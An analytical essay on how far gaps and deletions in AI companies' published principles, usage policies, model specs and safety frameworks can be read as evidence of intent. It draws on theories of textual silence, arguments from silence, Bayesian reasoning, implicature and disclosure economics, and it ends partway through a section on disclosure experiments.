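# Reading omissions in AI company principles as evidence of intent

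## The documents, the kinds of omission and the meanings of intent

Companies that build AI models publish documents about their values, what customers may do with the models, catastrophic risks and how the models should behave. Journalists, researchers and campaigners read these documents closely and often take a missing topic or promise as a sign of what the company intends.

In one such case, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. Most American charities state their mission on a yearly form they file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority, which makes the forms public. On its form for 2022, which the Indian news site BOOM quoted, OpenAI gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by any need for a financial return. On the form for 2024, the mission was "to ensure that artificial general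 intelligence benefits all of humanity". A scholar of nonprofit accountability noticed the omission and pointed out, on the website of the Fletcher School at Tufts University, that it came as OpenAI was changing from a nonprofit into a business increasingly focused on profits. Fortune (2026) reported concern that the company would now put less weight on safety.

The loss of "safely" from OpenAI's filings may also have been a side effect of shortening the mission statement. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the filings year by year and found that OpenAI had cut the statement from several sentences to one, removing "safely" along with almost everything else. Willison still joked that OpenAI could now get on with making money, but such a broad cut doesn't show that whoever made it had any view about "safely" in particular.

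The strength of an omission as evidence of a company's intent depends a good deal on which document it is in and how it came about. It also depends on what the reader means by "intent", a word that covers several different claims.

### Four kinds of document

Principles are a company's short public statement of its values and aims, such as OpenAI's Charter of 2018 or the five principles that OpenAI (2026) restated in its public policy agenda in June. Leaders issue them for staff, legislators and the public at once. They constrain the company only loosely, because an outsider can hardly test whether it has lived up to a word like "empowerment". They also tend to stay in place for years, though one of OpenAI's five principles is a readiness to change its positions.

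A usage policy is much more specific. It sets out what customers may and may not do with a company's models, and the company can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revises its policy every year. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) came out on October 8, and the new rules applied from November 12. Anthropic says that most of the changes clarify existing rules and that some respond to misuse it observed over the past year. Such a policy mainly binds customers, so deleting a prohibition widens what other people may do with Claude and is only indirect evidence of what Anthropic itself will do.

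A behaviour specification describes how a company's model should behave, including what it should refuse, whose instructions take priority and how it should handle sensitive questions. The best-known is OpenAI's Model Spec. Company researchers write these documents partly for the people who train the model and partly for the public, who can use them to tell a fault from a design decision. The model may not always behave as specified. OpenAI published the first version of the Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times since, so this kind of document changes faster than principles do. Its drafters also rely on general rules to cover particular cases, so a missing rule may mean only that they thought a broader one was enough.

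Safety frameworks matter most in arguments about intent because they contain a company's promises about its own conduct. A safety framework is a company's published policy for finding and managing catastrophic risks from its most capable models, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) say that such a policy should name a measurable sign of danger and a matching safeguard. Under such a policy, a company whose model reaches the danger level must have the safeguard in place or pause development or deployment. Regulators, investors and business customers all have reasons to read these frameworks.

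How binding a framework is depends on its wording. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as large as a pause, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Frameworks were voluntary at first, but lawmakers in the European Union and California have since attached legal duties to them.

Most of these frameworks trace back to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit on AI in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to publish protocols for testing their models for severe risks and for reducing those risks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had already put forward the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published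 frameworks by December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The other eight of the twenty signatories had omitted the entire document.

The twelve frameworks differ a good deal in content. METR found security or access measures for released models in all of them, but capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a company must add protections) in only nine and conditions for halting development in only eight. All twelve companies also reserved the right to revise their frameworks and described how they would do it, so a revision does not in itself breach a framework.

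### Four kinds of omission

An *absence* is a topic or commitment that was never in the document. According to METR, Meta's framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon also cover AI that automates AI research. Absences are easy to find, perhaps too easy, because every text leaves out infinitely many things. Finding one depends on a checklist of topics, and the choice of checklist needs to be justified. METR's checklist comes from what other companies included.

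A *removal* is a topic or commitment that appeared in an earlier version of a document but not in the later one. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reported that Anthropic removed journalism from the list of high-risk uses in its November 2026 usage policy. With a removal, the reader checks the document against the company's own earlier text, so the comparison is much harder to dismiss as a product of the reader's own preoccupations. Somebody must also have edited the document, whereas a topic can be absent without anybody having done anything.

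*Weakening* keeps the commitment but makes it less binding, as when drafters change "will" to "may". For example, Rijo reported that the same revision ended the blanket ban on political campaigns using Claude for personalised vote targeting. Weakening is harder to judge than outright removal, because a narrower rule may be a retreat or an improvement. Stelling and colleagues argue that unless companies publish change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change to a safety framework is a legitimate adaptation or a weaker commitment.

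In a *relocation*, a commitment is removed from one document but still appears in another. Rules can also move within a single document. Until 2026, Anthropic's rules against networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites were spread across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The company then gathered them into one new section on deceptive activity. A reader who compared only the old and new elections sections would find rules missing that Anthropic had kept elsewhere in the document.

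By these definitions, OpenAI's omission of "safely" from its mission statement is a removal. OpenAI's safety framework, which METR quotes, contains a far more exact promise, that OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. That promise did not move there from the mission statement, so the omission is not a relocation. But anyone who argues from the mission statement to OpenAI's attitude to safety has to account for the framework too.

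A reader can't always tell what kind of omission a gap is. METR's tables cover only one version of each framework, so a blank could mean that the company never included something or that it removed it. Only earlier versions of the framework would show which happened.

### Silences that mislead and silences that do not

These four terms describe what happened to a text, but not why a writer might omit something. The most useful classification for that comes from outside AI. In a 2002 study of how American newspapers wrote about homelessness, the linguist Thomas Huckin defined a textual silence as the omission of information pertinent to the topic. He distinguished five types, which Dressen (2002) summarises in *Identifying textual silence in scientific research articles*.

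With a *speech-act* silence, the writer wants the reader to notice the gap and draw a conclusion from it. Someone offered coffee or tea who replies "I would like coffee" has turned down the tea without mentioning it. A *presuppositional* silence leaves out what the writer assumes readers already know, as when the drafters of a usage policy do not explain what a chatbot is. A *discreet* silence protects confidences, spares feelings or respects a taboo. A company is being discreet when it describes its defences against model theft only in outline, since a full description would help thieves.

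*Genre-based* silences come from the conventions of a type of document. *Hearing Silence* (2015), an article on what résumé conventions exclude, quotes Huckin's conditions for this type: convention keeps certain topics out, the conventions vary between cultures, and the author may be aware of the omission but does not use it to communicate or manipulate. This is why a one-sentence mission statement omits nearly everything. The article also cautions that conventions are themselves open to question. Convention can explain why one company leaves out a topic, but it doesn't explain why the whole industry does.

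The remaining kind is the *manipulative* silence, in which the writer deliberately conceals relevant information from the reader. Huckin's own material shows how hard it is to identify. Journalists often mentioned drug use, insanity or laziness as causes of homelessness and rarely mentioned other sides of the problem. Such coverage can give a slanted picture without a false sentence in any article. Eubanks (2021), in *Rugged Truth*, quotes Huckin's view that this type is the hardest to identify because it is the least tied to any linguistic form. An analyst has to rely on the social and political setting instead.

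Of the five types, only the manipulative silence is meant to mislead. A speech-act silence is nearly the opposite, because it works only if the reader notices it. Dressen's summary also includes a sixth type, the *incidental* silence, which is accidental. Any discussion of company documents should include this type, because busy people write those documents to deadlines.

The types matter because the same omission fits several of them. OpenAI's removal of "safely" would be a speech-act silence if it was meant to reassure investors, and a manipulative one if OpenAI hoped nobody would notice. Willison's comparison of the filings fits a genre-based or an incidental silence at least as well. The wording of the form is the same under all of these readings, so choosing between them would take evidence from outside the form.

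### Three senses of intent

People who say that an omission was "intentional" may be making any of three claims.

People who say an omission shows intent may mean that someone at the company saw the topic or the promise and decided to leave it out. They may be talking about the motive for that decision. Or they may mean that the company plans to do what the text no longer rules out. Headlines tend to move from the first claim to the third, but each claim needs quite different evidence.

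Somebody at OpenAI certainly chose the new sentence, which omits "safely". It is less certain that anybody weighed the loss of that word. But the text is so short and so public that it seems likely someone noticed.

The motive is harder to establish, and there are four possibilities, which could all be true together. OpenAI may have wanted a shorter statement. It may have wanted consistency, because the new sentence is the one it uses for its mission elsewhere, in wording that goes back to the 2018 Charter. It may have been acting out of legal caution. The Fletcher School article notes that OpenAI faces several lawsuits over the safety of its products, and a lawyer might prefer that the company's tax filings contain no promise of safety. Finally, OpenAI may have wanted to please investors, which is the motive that worried Fortune's readers.

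The form of an omission is not direct evidence of a plan to build or release models less safely. A company can delete a promise and still do what it promised. In California, for example, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework, so its lawyers may press for softer wording of a commitment that the engineers fully intend to keep. A company may also plan something that its documents never ruled out and that no drafter thought about, in which case it has a plan but nobody knowingly chose to omit anything.

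### Whether a company can intend anything

Researchers, policy staff, lawyers and executives all work on a text before the company publishes it, and they may want different things from it. The discussion so far has simplified this by treating the company as if it were one person.

Legal scholars have debated the same difficulty with legislatures for decades. The title of a 1992 article by the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*, gave the sceptics their slogan. *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (Doerfler 2017) sets out the two-part sceptical argument.

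The first part concerns preferences. Each member of a group can have a sensible ranking of the options while the group as a whole has none. Suppose three executives must decide whether to keep, soften or delete a promise to pause training. The head of research ranks them keep, soften, delete. The head of product ranks them soften, delete, keep. The general counsel, who thinks a vague promise invites lawsuits and earns no credit, ranks them delete, keep, soften. Two of the three prefer keeping the promise to softening it, two prefer softening it to deleting it, and two prefer deleting it to keeping it. If they vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, whichever option enters last will win. The promise may therefore be deleted because of the order of the votes, and "the company wanted it gone" would then be a poor description of what happened.

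The other part concerns reasons, since people who vote the same way may do so for different ends. In Doerfler's example, one legislator backs a policy as the more effective option, while another backs it as a less effective one that still gives adequate political cover. Shepsle concludes that individual legislators have many intents and that there is no single legislative intent.

Doerfler accepts that Congress has few intentions of its own but rejects this argument for that conclusion. Doerfler argues that adding up individual attitudes is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish a shared intention. It is not sufficient because two strangers who happen to walk side by side through a park both intend to walk there but are not taking a walk together. It is not necessary because groups can delegate. If a corporation's general counsel intends to settle a lawsuit, one can say that the corporation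 intends to, even if other members have never heard of the suit, because they share an intention to leave legal strategy to the general counsel. The objection matters for companies because they have many such arrangements, whereas Congress has none with the sponsors of a bill.

In *Group Responsibility* (2019), the philosopher Christian List argues that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, over and above its members, building on a 2011 book about group agency that he wrote with the philosopher Philip Pettit. On this account, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that encode its goals, and the capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals. A firm can meet all three conditions. List disagrees with the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who held that talk of a group's beliefs is a metaphor for what all or most of its members believe. List accepts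 that this may be true of a loose collection such as the industrial working class, but not of a corporation.

List gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, yet nobody was legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. If only individuals can be responsible, part of the blame for such a disaster may belong to no one. Similarly, if a safety framework has a serious gap that no individual drafter meant to leave, the company might still be responsible for it on List's view.

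The case for group agents seems persuasive, but it gives limited help in interpreting omissions. List's conditions for agency are undemanding (on List's own account, a thermostat can be interpreted as meeting them), and they concern how an entity behaves across many situations, so one deleted sentence is weak evidence about a company's goals in that sense. Doerfler's point about delegation is more useful in practice. If executives have put a policy team in charge of a document, the team's knowing choice to omit something is the company's choice, even if the chief executive never read the draft. But the team's authority may cover only the wording. People who can strike a sentence about military customers from a usage policy do not necessarily decide whether the company signs a military contract, and evidence of a plan has to come from the people who do.

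## When silence counts as evidence

Historians make an *argument from silence* when they conclude that an event never happened, or that an author had never heard of it, because a source leaves it out. Such arguments have a mixed record. One modern book argued that Marco Polo never reached China, partly because his account omits tea, foot-binding and the Great Wall, but most historians disagree. Pliny the Younger described the eruption of Vesuvius in detail without mentioning the destruction of Pompeii, which certainly happened. The argument is safer with the *Notitia Dignitatum*, a late Roman register, because it covers all the provinces of the empire. If a province is missing from it, historians can fairly safely conclude that the province did not exist at the time.

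The Roman register is different because its compilers set out to list everything of one kind. The philosopher John Lange made this a condition of the argument from silence in 1966. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, sets out the three conditions that Lange took from historians' handbooks: a surviving document must not mention the event, its author must have meant to list every event of that class, and the author must have been unable to overlook this one. Lange thought the argument could be suggestive but never conclusive.

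Duncan illustrates the difficulty with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears from its stable at night. Nobody mentions hearing the dog bark, so Holmes infers that the dog knew the thief. He is right, but Duncan points out that the dog could have been asleep, drugged like the stable boy or busy with food, and that the witnesses could have missed the barking or lied about it. Holmes does not seem to check these possibilities, but he sensibly uses the inference as a lead, which takes him to better evidence.

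Duncan's other case is the apostle Paul, whose letters contain very little about the life of Jesus. On its own, this shows only that Paul may not have known much about it. To conclude that he probably did not, a historian needs the further premise that Paul would have mentioned the main events if he had known of them. Nearly all the disagreement is about that premise, and the letters do not settle it.

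As Milstead explains in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, the philosopher Timothy McGrew broke the premise into three questions in 2014. If the event happened, how likely is it that the author noticed it? If the author noticed it, how likely is it that they recorded it? If they recorded it, how likely is it that the record survived and that historians know of it? Multiplying the three probabilities gives roughly the chance of finding a mention today.

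Milstead gives figures for a reader who starts with a probability of 0.5 that the event never happened. If the answer to each question is 0.9, the chance of a mention is about 73%, and not finding one raises the reader's probability to 0.79. If each answer is 0.67, the chance of a mention is only 30%, and not finding one raises the reader's probability to just under 0.6.

Another philosopher, Elliott Sober, had examined the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" in similar terms in 2009. The slogan is good advice when a search would probably have found nothing anyway, as with many missing fossils, but bad advice when a search would very probably have found something.

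Historians use a source's silence about an event to argue that it didn't happen. The closest equivalent for company documents is to argue that a company has no rule because its document doesn't state one. Concluding that the company plans to do what the rule would have forbidden requires a further inference.

### Four conditions, tested on company documents

Lange's and McGrew's analyses suggest four conditions for an omission to be strong evidence: the author knew of the matter, had reason to mention it, and had room to do so in that kind of document, and the text survives complete.

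Large AI companies usually meet the condition about knowledge. Meta's safety framework does not cover AI that automates AI research, but Meta's staff almost certainly know about the subject, since their competitors' frameworks cover it. The condition fails for new problems. Anthropic's 2026 usage policy bans using Claude to build fake sites that manipulate AI answers. If a policy from a few years earlier has no such rule, the most likely reason is that nobody had thought of the problem.

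It is harder to show that the drafters had a reason to mention the matter. The best case is a list that they present as complete. Anthropic removed journalism from its list of high-risk uses, so a customer can conclude that the extra requirements for such uses no longer apply to journalism as such. This argument from silence is sound, but it establishes only what the rule is, not Anthropic's motive. OpenAI's Model Spec is a poorer case because it relies on general rules. Drafters may also have reasons not to mention something, such as the risk of a lawsuit or of helping a thief, so the reader has to weigh these against the reasons to mention it.

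How much a document has room to cover depends on its genre. A safety framework dozens of pages long has space for any major risk. OpenAI's mission statement is one sentence, which explains why it doesn't mention biological weapons. Lack of space doesn't fully explain the removal of "safely", though, because one more word would have fit.

A company's web page from last year usually survives, either online or in an archive. But the text also has to be complete, so the reader has to check that a missing rule hasn't moved to another document. Some of the company's rules may also be in internal documents.

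Many readers never open the document and rely on someone else's account of it. Milstead examines a Victorian argument with this weakness. Walter Cassels, a critic of orthodox Christianity, argued that the second-century bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's works are lost, so Cassels relied on the later historian Eusebius, who had read them and reported no reference to those Gospels. McGrew's three questions therefore apply twice, once to Papias and once to Eusebius. If all six probabilities are 0.95, the argument is about as strong as one with three probabilities of 0.9. If all six are 0.6, it barely changes an undecided reader's view.

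Anyone who argues from a blank in METR's tables of safety frameworks, or from a news story about a revised policy, is in Cassels's position. The company may have made the commitment without METR or the journalist recording it. Checking the original is much easier than it was for Cassels, because it is normally online.

### The likelihood ratio

The conditions help a reader judge how strong an omission is as evidence, and a short formula turns that judgement into a conclusion. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the omission is if the company has the suspected intent, divided by how probable it is if the company does not. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives:

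posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so a probability of 0.2 is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The prior odds are what the reader believed before seeing the omission, and the posterior odds are what the reader should believe afterwards. The two are equal when the likelihood ratio is 1.

In this example, intent means a plan, and a reader thinks there is a 0.2 probability that a company plans to permit some use of its models, such as military targeting. The numbers here and in the examples that follow are invented to show how the reasoning works.

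In one case, the company has removed a ban on the use from its usage policy. The reader judges that a company with such a plan would remove the ban with probability 0.6, since it might instead keep the ban for now or grant quiet exceptions. A company without the plan might also remove it, perhaps while tidying up the policy, with probability 0.15. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.15, which is 4. The odds of a plan therefore rise from 0.25 to 1, and the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, which still leaves the reader undecided.

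In the other case, the company publishes half a page of principles that have never mentioned the use. A company with the plan would omit the topic with probability 0.95, and a company without it would do so with probability 0.85, because half a page leaves out nearly everything. The ratio is about 1.1, so the omission raises the probability of a plan only slightly, to about 0.22.

The omission would be weak evidence even if the company were more cunning, because companies without the plan also leave the topic out most of the time. If a company with the plan were certain to leave it out, the ratio would be 1 divided by 0.85, or about 1.18, and the posterior would still be only 0.23.

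With the same numbers, finding a ban in the half-page statement would be more informative than not finding one. A company that has the plan would include a ban with probability 0.05, and a company that doesn't would include one with probability 0.15. The ratio is one third, so finding a ban lowers the probability of a plan from 0.2 to about 0.08. Readers of short statements may therefore learn more from what the drafters included than from what they left out.

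A removal is weaker evidence of intent when the company is rewriting its whole policy, just as an absence is weaker evidence when the document is short. Suppose the rewrite alone has some chance of eliminating the ban, whatever the company plans. If it doesn't eliminate the ban, the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.15 apply.

| Chance that the rewrite cuts the ban anyway | Removal if there is a plan | Removal if there is no plan | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a plan |
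|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.150 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.720 | 0.405 | 1.8 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.880 | 0.745 | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.960 | 0.915 | 1.05 | 0.21 |

OpenAI's removal of "safely" from its mission statement probably belongs near the bottom of this table, since OpenAI cut most of the statement at the same time. A company might order a general rewrite to hide one deletion, so the rewrite is also evidence. But its likelihood ratio is unlikely to be far above 1, because companies rewrite their policies for many reasons, and Anthropic does it every year.

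The prior matters as much as the likelihood ratio. Two readers can agree that the removal has a ratio of 4 and still disagree about the company. A reader who starts with a probability of 0.05 ends at about 0.17, while one who starts at 0.5 ends at 0.8.

Lange doubted that anybody could find real probabilities for a one-off historical event and expected historians to go on relying on hunches. Duncan objects that Bayes' theorem needs numbers put in before it can produce any, and concludes that the argument depends on how far the audience trusts an expert's judgement. Milstead's answer is to try the highest and lowest defensible figures. Company documents are also numerous, similar and frequently revised, which ancient sources rarely are. A reader can count how often companies drop a given kind of clause to get at least a rough estimate of how common innocent removals are.

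The psychology paper *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) treats silence as the result of a conflict between what a source wants people to believe and the need to be accurate. Someone accused of an affair would like to deny it, but if the accusation is true and they are reluctant to lie, they can say nothing instead. On this model, silence is most informative when the source is well informed, has a stake in the answer and would face consequences for a false statement.

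In their first experiment, 325 British participants read about a politician who ignored a question on whether tax reforms had worked. Participants took the silence as a sign that the reforms had failed. They drew a stronger conclusion when the politician was a finance minister rather than a junior member of parliament, and when the question was asked in Parliament, where lying was illegal, rather than by a journalist in the street. The average answers closely matched the model's predictions.

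A second experiment, about a worker who would not say whether a colleague had misbehaved, only partly matched the predictions. When the worker was the colleague's enemy, participants drew stronger conclusions from his silence if he knew less and the setting was informal, the opposite of the prediction. Young and colleagues suggest that participants may have expected workers to be loyal to one another, which would give the worker another reason to stay silent.

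If the model is right, a missing promise is stronger evidence in a safety framework, where a false statement can lead to a fine, than in a set of principles that is easy to write. But Young and colleagues also point out that a real obstacle to speaking, such as a court case, can explain a silence. The threat of a fine is such an obstacle, because it makes lawyers wary of firm promises. Also, the people in the experiments had ignored a direct question, whereas usually nobody has asked a policy's drafters anything.

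### What a reader may infer from "some"

In ordinary conversation, people often draw conclusions from what others leave unsaid, and they are usually right. The philosopher Paul Grice explains why in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), arguing that talk is normally a cooperative activity in which each person contributes what its purpose requires. One resulting rule, the maxim of Quantity, is to be as informative as required. Grice compares this to helping someone mend a car. If they need four screws, the helper should hand over four, not two or six.

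Listeners rely on this maxim to work out what a speaker means but does not say, which Grice called an *implicature*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example "Some athletes smoke", from which a listener normally gathers that not all of them do. The listener reasons roughly that "All athletes smoke" would have been just as short and more informative, so a cooperative speaker who knew it to be true would have said it. The listener also assumes that this speaker would know whether it is true, and so concludes that it is not. The word "some" does not itself mean "not all", because the speaker can add "indeed, all do" without contradiction.

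The inference fails if the speaker is uninformed. A person who is asked whether all athletes smoke and replies "Some athletes smoke" may only mean that they don't know about the rest. The handbook chapter *Saying, meaning, and implicating* quotes John Stuart Mill making this point in 1867. He held that "some" suggests "not all" only if the speaker must have known whether "all" was true.

The inference from silence also fails if the speaker is not cooperating. Grice notes that a speaker may quietly break a maxim, which is liable to mislead the listener. A speaker may also openly opt out, for example by saying "my lips are sealed." Or two maxims may clash, because the speaker cannot say more without going beyond the evidence. Companies do all of these things. A company opts out when it describes its security measures only in outline and explains why. Its drafters face a clash when they leave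 out a safety threshold because nobody yet knows how to measure it.

Grice's definition of implicature covers only what people convey *by saying* something, so it does not strictly apply to a topic that a document leaves out altogether. Swanson (2016), in *Omissive Implicature*, extends the idea to such cases, arguing that in some contexts not saying something conveys that the speaker lacked sufficient reason, all things considered, to say it. Colonna Dahlman (2021), in *The non-saying of what should have been said*, argues that even some of Grice's own cases depend partly on the speaker's not saying what would have been normal. In one, a teacher writing a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job praises only the student's English and attendance. Because everyone knows what an academic reference is for, readers understand that the student is no good at philosophy.

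Corporate documents only partly qualify. Grice admitted that letter writing and quarrels fit the cooperative model badly, and a company's public statements resemble both, because readers cannot interrupt and some are opponents. A usage policy comes closest, because customers need to know what they may do, the company wants them to know, and the drafters know the rules because they make them. A customer can reasonably infer that a use missing from the list of prohibitions is allowed, unless a more general clause prohibits it.

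Principles qualify much less well. Their audiences want different things from them, so there is no agreed amount of information that the maxim of Quantity could require. Promises about the future also raise Mill's problem. If a safety framework does not specify what a company will do when a model reaches some level of danger, its executives may not have decided, in which case readers should conclude that the executives don't know what they will do, rather than that they won't act.

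Even where the inference works, readers learn only what the company was willing for them to understand. They cannot use it to uncover a hidden plan, because the inference assumes the company is being cooperative, and a company hiding a plan is not. Economists have a different argument, which does not depend on cooperation, for why readers might assume the worst of anyone who withholds information.

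### Errors that recur

The most common mistake is to choose the omission after learning what happened. Suppose a company signs a military contract, and a critic then searches its old principles, finds nothing about military work, and reads the gap as a warning. If the company had started selling advertising instead, the critic would have found nothing about advertising either. *Rule 10 for history of philosophy* tells readers of dead philosophers that *silence is not louder than words*. Those readers tend to expect an author to have mentioned whatever interests them.

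Some silences still count as evidence despite this objection. In the discussion of that rule, one contributor defends treating John Locke's failure to address the justice of the slave trade as significant. Locke had invested in the trade and had helped write a constitution for Carolina that gave slaveowners almost absolute power. His own life, and not only modern concerns, therefore gives readers reason to expect him to discuss the subject. A critic of an AI company can look for similar support, for example in what the company's executives were telling legislators when it published the document.

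Choosing which omission to examine after comparing the versions also distorts the probabilities. If a policy covers twenty topics and each independently has a 0.15 chance of disappearing in a revision for innocent reasons, the chance that at least one disappears is about 96%. A reader who looks for any suspicious removal will nearly always find one, and cannot then use 0.15 as if they had checked only that topic. It helps to write down which topics to check before comparing the versions.

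Readers also tend to ignore the other things that the drafters left out. OpenAI's mission statement lost both "safely" and the phrase about being unconstrained by a need for financial return. Someone who quotes only one of these deletions will probably tell a story about safety or profit alone. Both stories may be true, but the reader needs the full list of deletions, including those that fit no sinister theory, to judge how far ordinary shortening explains them. If nine out of ten comparable phrases are gone, the loss of any one of them is weak evidence.

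Finally, people count one rewrite as several independent signs. If a company removes three safety commitments and each removal has a likelihood ratio of 4, the ratios can be multiplied only if the removals are independent of one another, both assuming there is a plan and assuming there isn't. The combined ratio would then be 64, and a prior of 0.2 would become 0.94. If an editor instead deleted a whole section that happened to contain all three commitments, the second and third removals add nothing to the first, which raises the probability only to 0.5. Three removals in separate revisions, by different teams, would come closer to 0.94. Press coverage makes the mistake easier, because several articles about the same deletion can feel like several pieces of evidence.

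## What disclosure theory and experiments show about withheld information

Economists' argument for assuming the worst concerns a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that buyers who reason correctly will make such a seller reveal the quality, even if it is poor. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, found that buyers expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product. Economists call this result *unravelling*.

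### Unravelling with five quality levels

Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every seller stays silent, buyers expect the average and pay 3.

A seller at level 5 can do better by proving it and collecting 5. Once those sellers disclose, only sellers at levels 1 to 4 are silent. Their average is 2.5, so buyers pay a silent seller 2.5, and sellers at level 4 gain by disclosing too. That leaves levels 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so sellers at level 3 also have a reason to disclose. Buyers then pay silent sellers 1.5, and sellers at level 2 can get 2 by disclosing. Only sellers at level 1 are left, and buyers pay them 1 whether or not they disclose.

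Buyers can work this out without any experience of the seller. Grossman's example is a box that holds up to 100 apples, sold by someone who may be vague but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would earn more by promising at least seven. If there is no label, they conclude the box is empty. The reasoning holds even if the seller is a monopolist.

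By this argument, every gap in an AI company's safety framework would be close to a confession, but only if four assumptions hold: the information is verifiable, disclosing it is free, buyers know that the seller has it, and buyers draw the right inference from silence. Grossman counts a diamond's weight as verifiable because anyone can weigh the stone after the sale, but not a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody can say precisely what "best" means.

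### Costs and ignorance

Economists soon worked out what happens when disclosure is not free or the seller may know nothing. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises these two standard exceptions, which the accounting scholars Robert Verrecchia and Ronald Dye introduced in 1983 and 1985 respectively. The five quality levels can illustrate both.

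In Verrecchia's exception, disclosure has a cost, and sellers below some quality threshold stay silent. Suppose that proving quality costs 1.2. A level 5 seller still discloses, because it nets 3.8 instead of the 3 it would get by staying silent. A level 4 seller also discloses, netting 2.8 instead of 2.5. Silence is then worth 2, and a level 3 seller would net only 1.8 by disclosing, so it stays silent and the unravelling stops. Buyers therefore can't tell a mediocre product from a terrible one. If the cost were above 2, no seller would disclose.

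A detailed report on how an AI company's model performed in a test of biological knowledge takes staff time to prepare, and it may help competitors or people with bad intentions. The company might therefore not publish the result even if it is fairly reassuring.

Dye's exception concerns sellers who may have nothing to disclose. Suppose that 50 of 100 sellers have never had their product tested, and that the other 50 know their quality, with ten at each level from 1 to 5. The untested sellers have to stay silent, and their products average 3. If the 20 sellers at levels 1 and 2 also stay silent, the average quality of the silent group is about 2.57. Because that average is between 2 and 3, sellers at levels 1 and 2 do better by staying silent, and those at level 3 or above do better by disclosing.

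An AI company that knows about a risk may still not know how a particular model performs on it. If the company publishes no test result, it may never have run the test, or it may have disliked the result. Outsiders can rule out the first explanation if they can establish that the company ran the test, for instance because the company had announced it in advance.

Silence is still a bad sign in both examples, because buyers pay a silent seller 2 or 2.57 instead of the overall average of 3. But it is a much weaker sign than it would be under unravelling, and a reader who assumed the worst would usually be wrong.

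### How people read silence in experiments

The fourth assumption is about psychology, and economists have tested it in the laboratory. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or send nothing, but could not lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more when the guesses were higher, so unravelling predicts that receivers will treat silence as a 1.

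Senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones. They were right to do so because many receivers were not sceptical enough when a number was withheld. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average.

Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, repeated one version of this game with 60 students at the University of Maryland, half of them senders and half receivers. The students played 50 rounds and learned nothing about the results until the end. The results were similar to the original ones:

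| Secret number | Share of senders who disclosed it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 29.1% |
| 3 | 72.5% |
| 4 | 91.7% |
| 5 | 94.6% |

When the sender was silent, receivers guessed 2.25 on average, while the hidden numbers averaged 1.79, so receivers were too trusting. But a reader who applied the unravelling argument and always guessed 1 would have been further from the true average than they were. The disclosure rates imply that about half of the silent senders had a 1, and about a fifth had a 3 or more. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann likewise report that unravelling is mostly incomplete in experiments of this kind, and that the senders with the worst information are not the only ones who conceal.

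According to Farina and Leccese, unravelling was incomplete in every version of the experiment that Jin and colleagues ran, but disclosure rose over the rounds when players learned the results. It became almost complete when players also switched between the two roles, which gave receivers some experience of withholding information. Readers of company documents are more like the players who got no feedback, because they seldom find out what information, if any, an omission withheld.

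Farina and Leccese also gave another 60 students a version with two secret numbers, where the sender could show both, one or neither. This version is more like a safety framework that covers some risks and leaves out others. Senders showed exactly one number in 37% of rounds, and in 87% of those cases they hid the lower one (or one of two equal numbers). Senders expected receivers to be especially suspicious of a number hidden beside a visible one, but receivers weren't. They guessed about 2.6 for such numbers, whose true average was 1.83, and thought there was a real chance that the hidden number was higher than the visible one.

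A sender with plenty of good evidence may have no need to stay silent. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 414 students. Senders drew lettered balls from a red or yellow urn and wanted receivers to think the urn was red. A ball marked A was the best evidence, since 45% of the balls in the red urn were As, compared with 10% in the yellow one. When senders could show only one ball, those who had one showed it 66% of the time, and those who had fifty always showed one, usually an A.

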